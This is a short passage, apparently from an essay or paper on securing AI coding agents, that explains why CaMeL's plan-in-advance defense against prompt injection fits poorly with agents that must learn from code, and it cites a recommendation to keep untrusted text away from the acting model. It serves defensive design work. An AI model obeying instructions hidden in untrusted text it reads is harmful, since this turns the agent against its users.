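Nobody has simply adopted CaMeL's approach for coding, and the rate-limiting job shows why. The agent has to learn from the code where the key check is and how the service runs, and what it learns should change the plan. A planner that couldn't read the code would have to write a branch for every way the service might work. For a software engineering agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts, without requiring that model to plan every step in advance.
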